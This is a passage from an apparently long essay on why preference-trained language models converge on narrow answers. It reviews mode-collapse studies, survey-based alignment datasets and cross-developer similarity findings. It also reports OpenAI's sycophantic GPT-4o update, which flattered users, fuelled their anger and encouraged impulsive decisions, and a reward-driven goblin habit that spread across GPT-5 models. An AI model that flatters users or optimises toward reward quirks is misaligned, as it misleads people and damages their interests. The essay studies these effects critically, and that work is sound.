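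Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this in a preliminary study with about 200 people in each country. Participants evaluated ten sets of curated responses and could describe an alternative if none suited them. They also wrote their own ideal responses to four more prompts. The researchers sorted these responses by the values expressed in them and found that Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions were especially useful for distinguishing people's preferences. The samples were small and unrepresentative, but the result is evidence that the dimensions matter to people even when they aren't choosing from prewritten options.

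The main survey's curated responses could still exaggerate disagreement, because the researchers selected those that differed most clearly while seeming equally plausible. Some sets were also unbalanced, such as the one for "What capabilities do you have?", which contained two responses labelled secular-rational and none labelled traditional. The balanced responses may have had the opposite effect by drawing people towards the middle. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews the effects of offering a middle option, among other design choices.

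Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have chosen responses for reasons unrelated to these values and might have judged answers to their own questions differently. They don't claim that two dimensions capture everything people care about. They argue that if ordinary comparisons can't reveal even these broad differences, they are unlikely to reveal subtler ones.

They also concede that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem. The instruction asked for diverse values and the test measured values, so negatively correlated sampling may help much less with preferences that a model doesn't classify as values, such as a preference for plain sentences over bullet points. They note that the sets often varied in ways that don't fit either dimension, but they did not test whether models could learn those preferences.

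Participants also had to choose one of the four responses, even if they disliked them all. A neutral option would help reveal that dislike, but standard training methods can't use neutral answers directly. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the design of public space, describes a dataset of generated-image comparisons that included such an option. To train with DPO, the researchers had to reduce the raters' answers to a single preference for each pair. The dissertation treats neutral answers as a sign that people may need to discuss the question further or change the criteria.

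Raters can also write responses that the model didn't offer. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a process in which experts look for prompts that produce at least one unacceptable response, then substantially revise the response or write a new one. The unacceptable and expert responses become a training pair. Like the edited responses for Llama 3, the expert responses can express preferences that no candidate satisfies. But the process discards prompts on which every response is acceptable, so it would miss a habit that people tolerate but would rather replace.

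Writing answers takes more work than choosing them, and survey researchers face a similar problem. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, argues that closed questions became dominant because open answers are harder and more expensive to analyse, not because open answers measure opinion poorly.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. People chose from four responses according to their own opinions. The researchers supplied some of the prompts, and participants wrote others themselves. Participants explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so other researchers can see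 how much people disagree.

The dataset is less representative than the survey. All the raters needed some English, even if they worked in another language, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers therefore provide a subset with 2,215 raters that roughly matches the target populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses Community Alignment and PRISM to study reward models, and notes that PRISM's raters scored every response from 1 to 100, while Community Alignment's raters marked only their favourite of four. PRISM's scores therefore show how strongly people preferred one response to another. If a response in an unusual style loses in Community Alignment, the data don't show whether it came a close second or last.

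The dataset could still help answer the question the survey left open. In the first turn of each conversation, one of the four candidates was Llama's default response and the other three were negatively correlated samples. Researchers could therefore measure how often people reject the default for a response the model would rarely have given, including when people wrote the question themselves. Their written explanations could then show whether they wanted different values, a different style or a better answer.

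## Evidence from released models

If early behaviour locks in, finished models should give a narrow range of answers, and that range should have shrunk from round to round as raters had fewer different answers to choose from. Anyone can check a released model's range by asking it the same question many times. It is harder to find out when the range narrowed, because developers seldom release the models from each round.

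### The dispute over mode collapse

Users noticed narrow answers in OpenAI's models before GPT-4 came out. In the online post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose title uses a common name for severe concentration, a researcher writing as janus compared davinci, an early version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a later version trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight skew towards 42, while text-davinci-002's answers were heavily skewed towards 97. Text-davinci-002 also gave almost the same noncommittal reply every time it was asked "are bugs real?", assigning many of the words a probability above 99%.

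When janus changed a sentence in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the model usually returned to the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense. But when janus asked the model to imitate a Python program, the numbers were spread much more evenly, so the model could still produce the other answers.

janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but then learned that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on samples that people rated highly. Researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the work, followed up with *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found no preference for 97. They also found no consistent difference in entropy between the original and fine-tuned models across several prompts. They argued that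 RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model's entropy close to that of its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such constraint.

The essayist Gwern objected in the comments that the Conjecture researchers had measured only the variety of the next word. A model can word a story in many ways and still end every story with a wedding. In Gwern's use, text-davinci-003 wrote a much narrower range of poetry than text-davinci-002 and kept rhyming when told not to. The researchers accepted that the effect was hard to measure, and added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed lower entropy after RLHF.

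The two models also don't separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training as cleanly as participants in the dispute assumed. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples is also a way of learning from preferences, and in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, repeating it can have the same effect as RLHF. Both of OpenAI's methods may therefore have narrowed its models for the same reason.

### Variety after each stage of training

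Researchers need to control a model's whole training to find out which stage reduces variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with proximal policy optimisation.

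They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the model before and after RLHF. They measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and checking how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other.

After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, although the measure of logical variety hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the fine-tuned model's.

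Kirk and colleagues then used the reward model without reinforcement learning, to select the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model. Across different posts, the selected summaries varied at least as much in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's ordinary output. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts were more alike.

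This experiment had only one round, and its preference comparisons came from an earlier project with other models. Variety still fell, so the loss doesn't require repeated on-policy collection, although repeated rounds could make the loss worse.

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied. A stronger penalty is meant to have the opposite effect, so training may not have come close to the exact solution.

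The evidence is also weaker for assistants than for summarisers. In early tests on models trained to follow instructions, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety, though they suspected their measures don't work well on long answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-word predictions from the variety of its complete outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. This supports Gwern's objection that next-word entropy alone can mislead.

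### What each explanation predicts

At least five things could make a finished model narrow, and they predict different patterns:

| Explanation | When variety should fall | Whether developers' models should become alike |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Before preference training | If their examples are alike |
| The KL-penalised objective | In a single round, even with perfect comparisons | If their starting models and rewards are alike |
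| Raters' taste | In a single round, towards what raters like | Yes, if raters share the taste |
| Shared training data | Before fine-tuning, or whenever the shared data enters | Yes |
| Repeated on-policy collection | Gradually, and faster than with varied candidates | No, unless their early models are alike |

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of models' output with that of the text they are meant to match, and finds that it can be too high as well as too low. Fine-tuning can bring it closer to the target in both cases. The examples therefore matter more than the method, and a developer who fine-tunes on the phrases one model uses most should expect the fine-tuned model to repeat them.

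The objective could make a model's outputs less varied even if everything else worked perfectly. *KL Regularized RL is designed to mode collapse*, a set of notes on a 2025 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, summarises their claim that lost variety is often the correct solution to the objective rather than a failure of the algorithm. As with bullets and prose, the best policy can turn a mild preference among raters into a near certainty. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, if raters would choose a summary 62% of the time, the best policy multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

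Errors in the reward model would have the same effect. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended questions, and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The ratings and scores were less correlated among responses of similar quality. Some of that drop is to be expected, since correlations tend to shrink when quality varies less. But if a reward model scores two answers differently when people like them equally, training will favour the one with the higher score.

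### Raters' taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute mode collapse to a bias in the raters. They argue from findings in cognitive psychology that people systematically favour familiar text, and they report this bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises the result as a tendency for raters to choose the response to which a base model (one with no fine-tuning) assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. A reward model that learns people's choices perfectly will learn this bias too, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it.

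A very small bias among raters is enough to make a model give one answer almost every time. Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time compares it to a river 40% of the time and to each of ten other things 6% of the time. All eleven metaphors are equally good, but raters choose the river over any other 55% of the time because it is familiar. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the best policy uses the river in about 97% of its answers after a single round.

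This would be concentration without lock-in, since raters saw the alternatives and chose the river. They might still regret the result, because someone who slightly prefers the river in each comparison may not want to read about it every time. Raters can't express a wish for variety by choosing between two single responses.

The same researchers propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested this on simple questions with many possible answers, allowing up to 50 answers. The remedy's original prompt scored 79% for coverage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 69% with GPT-4o. Simply asking for many answers scored 89% and 90%, respectively, and another version of the remedy scored 90% and 84%.

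As with negatively correlated sampling, the models could give many answers that they rarely gave by default. This doesn't show that raters' taste caused the narrowing, since asking for several answers could restore variety regardless of what had reduced it.

### Similar answers from different developers

Jiang and colleagues also compared models with each other. They collected real questions that have many good answers, chose 100 of these questions, and sampled 50 responses to each one from each model. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. They then scored how similar pairs of responses were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

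Responses from a single model were very similar, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses to unrelated questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 for pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

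That comparison overstates the similarity, because two answers to the same question share a topic even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. Answers to the same question with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of response pairs scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate expected from different ideas, so part of the effect remains.

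Their results for metaphors about time are easier to interpret. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river, compared with 90.2% in the original researchers' data. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team knows how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but decided not to use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

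Lock-in from a lack of alternative candidates doesn't seem to explain why the river metaphor is so common. Among the newer responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% used the river. If a single model used it at that rate, about a quarter of independently sampled pairs would contain one river response and one with a different metaphor, so raters would have many chances to reject the river. However, individual models may be less varied than the pooled responses, which the researchers did not test.

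Asking a model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, also cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

### Whether similarity counts against lock-in

When models from several developers all prefer to compare time to a river, that suggests a common cause, such as the text they learned from or the taste of their raters. If lock-in usually preserved accidents, we would expect the developers' models to differ. One developer's first model might happen to compare time to a river and another's to a thief. Raters would then see mostly rivers at one company and mostly thieves at the other, and the two companies' models would stay different.

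The argument works only if the early models were independent, and they probably weren't. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their first models may all have preferred the river. On-policy rounds could then have preserved that preference at every company. The secular lean that Zhang and colleagues found across 21 models could have arisen the same way. Similarity is therefore evidence that on-policy rounds don't lock in accidents, but they may still lock in habits that the early models shared.

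Models may also pick up traits from other developers' models. Gwern argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that ChatGPT's text is now so common online, and so widely used to build competing models, that even models without RLHF reproduce its narrowness. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but did not test either. If this happens often, a trait that arises by chance in one company's models could spread to those of every other company.

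Base models trained before ChatGPT's release could help separate these explanations. If they already preferred the river as strongly as current assistants do, human text would be enough to explain the preference. If a phrase was rare in those models and appeared first in one company's assistant and later in the others, copying would be more likely. Neither result would show whether raters wanted the habit.

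Differences between developers are more likely to reveal accidents, and some remain. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses from the whole pool and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about 8, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that interchangeable models would average about 22. So models still have recognisable habits of their own, though these could as easily come from deliberate design as from an accident that lasted.

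### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI has described two unwanted model behaviours in enough detail to show roughly how each one spread. The first was sycophancy, which became noticeably worse with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

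The flattery came mainly from the reward. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A thumbs-up applies to one reply, so users could not use it to show that they would have preferred a franker answer. But the lack of alternatives doesn't fully explain the mistake. Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and such tests can include side-by-side comparisons. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. People's immediate choices were a poor guide to what was good for them,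 and more varied candidate replies would not have corrected that.

OpenAI could easily reverse the change because it still had the old model. It changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day, and finished in about 24 hours. The case doesn't show how hard it would have been to remove the flattery by further training, or whether later rounds would have corrected it.

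### Goblins in GPT-5

The second habit lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find the habit especially alarming until it grew again with GPT-5.4.

The source of the goblin mentions was Nerdy, a personality users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as everything else. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, this reward favoured responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" over responses to the same task without them.

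The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of this rise was probably generalisation during training, because the same weights produce responses with and without the instructions. OpenAI also describes a loop in which the model's own responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made later responses more likely to mention creatures. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with other creatures the model often mentioned, such as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

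GPT-5.5 is the most informative part of the case because OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. That fits the idea that stored, model-written examples carried the habit forward. It isn't proof, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may still have been in use. Training one copy with the creature examples and one without them would have shown how much the examples contributed.

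Removing the habit took more work than restoring an old model. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress mentions of goblins. OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes.

This is good evidence that a habit can survive from one model to the next, but it doesn't fit the usual account of lock-in. Answers without goblins were presumably always far more common, so raters could have preferred them. Answers with the creatures kept getting higher reward, and reused examples probably spread the habit. Some users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, but OpenAI doesn't report a test in which people chose between answers with and without goblins. It says that a single "little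 goblin" could even be charming, and a rater who saw only one answer at a time would have seen the habit that way.
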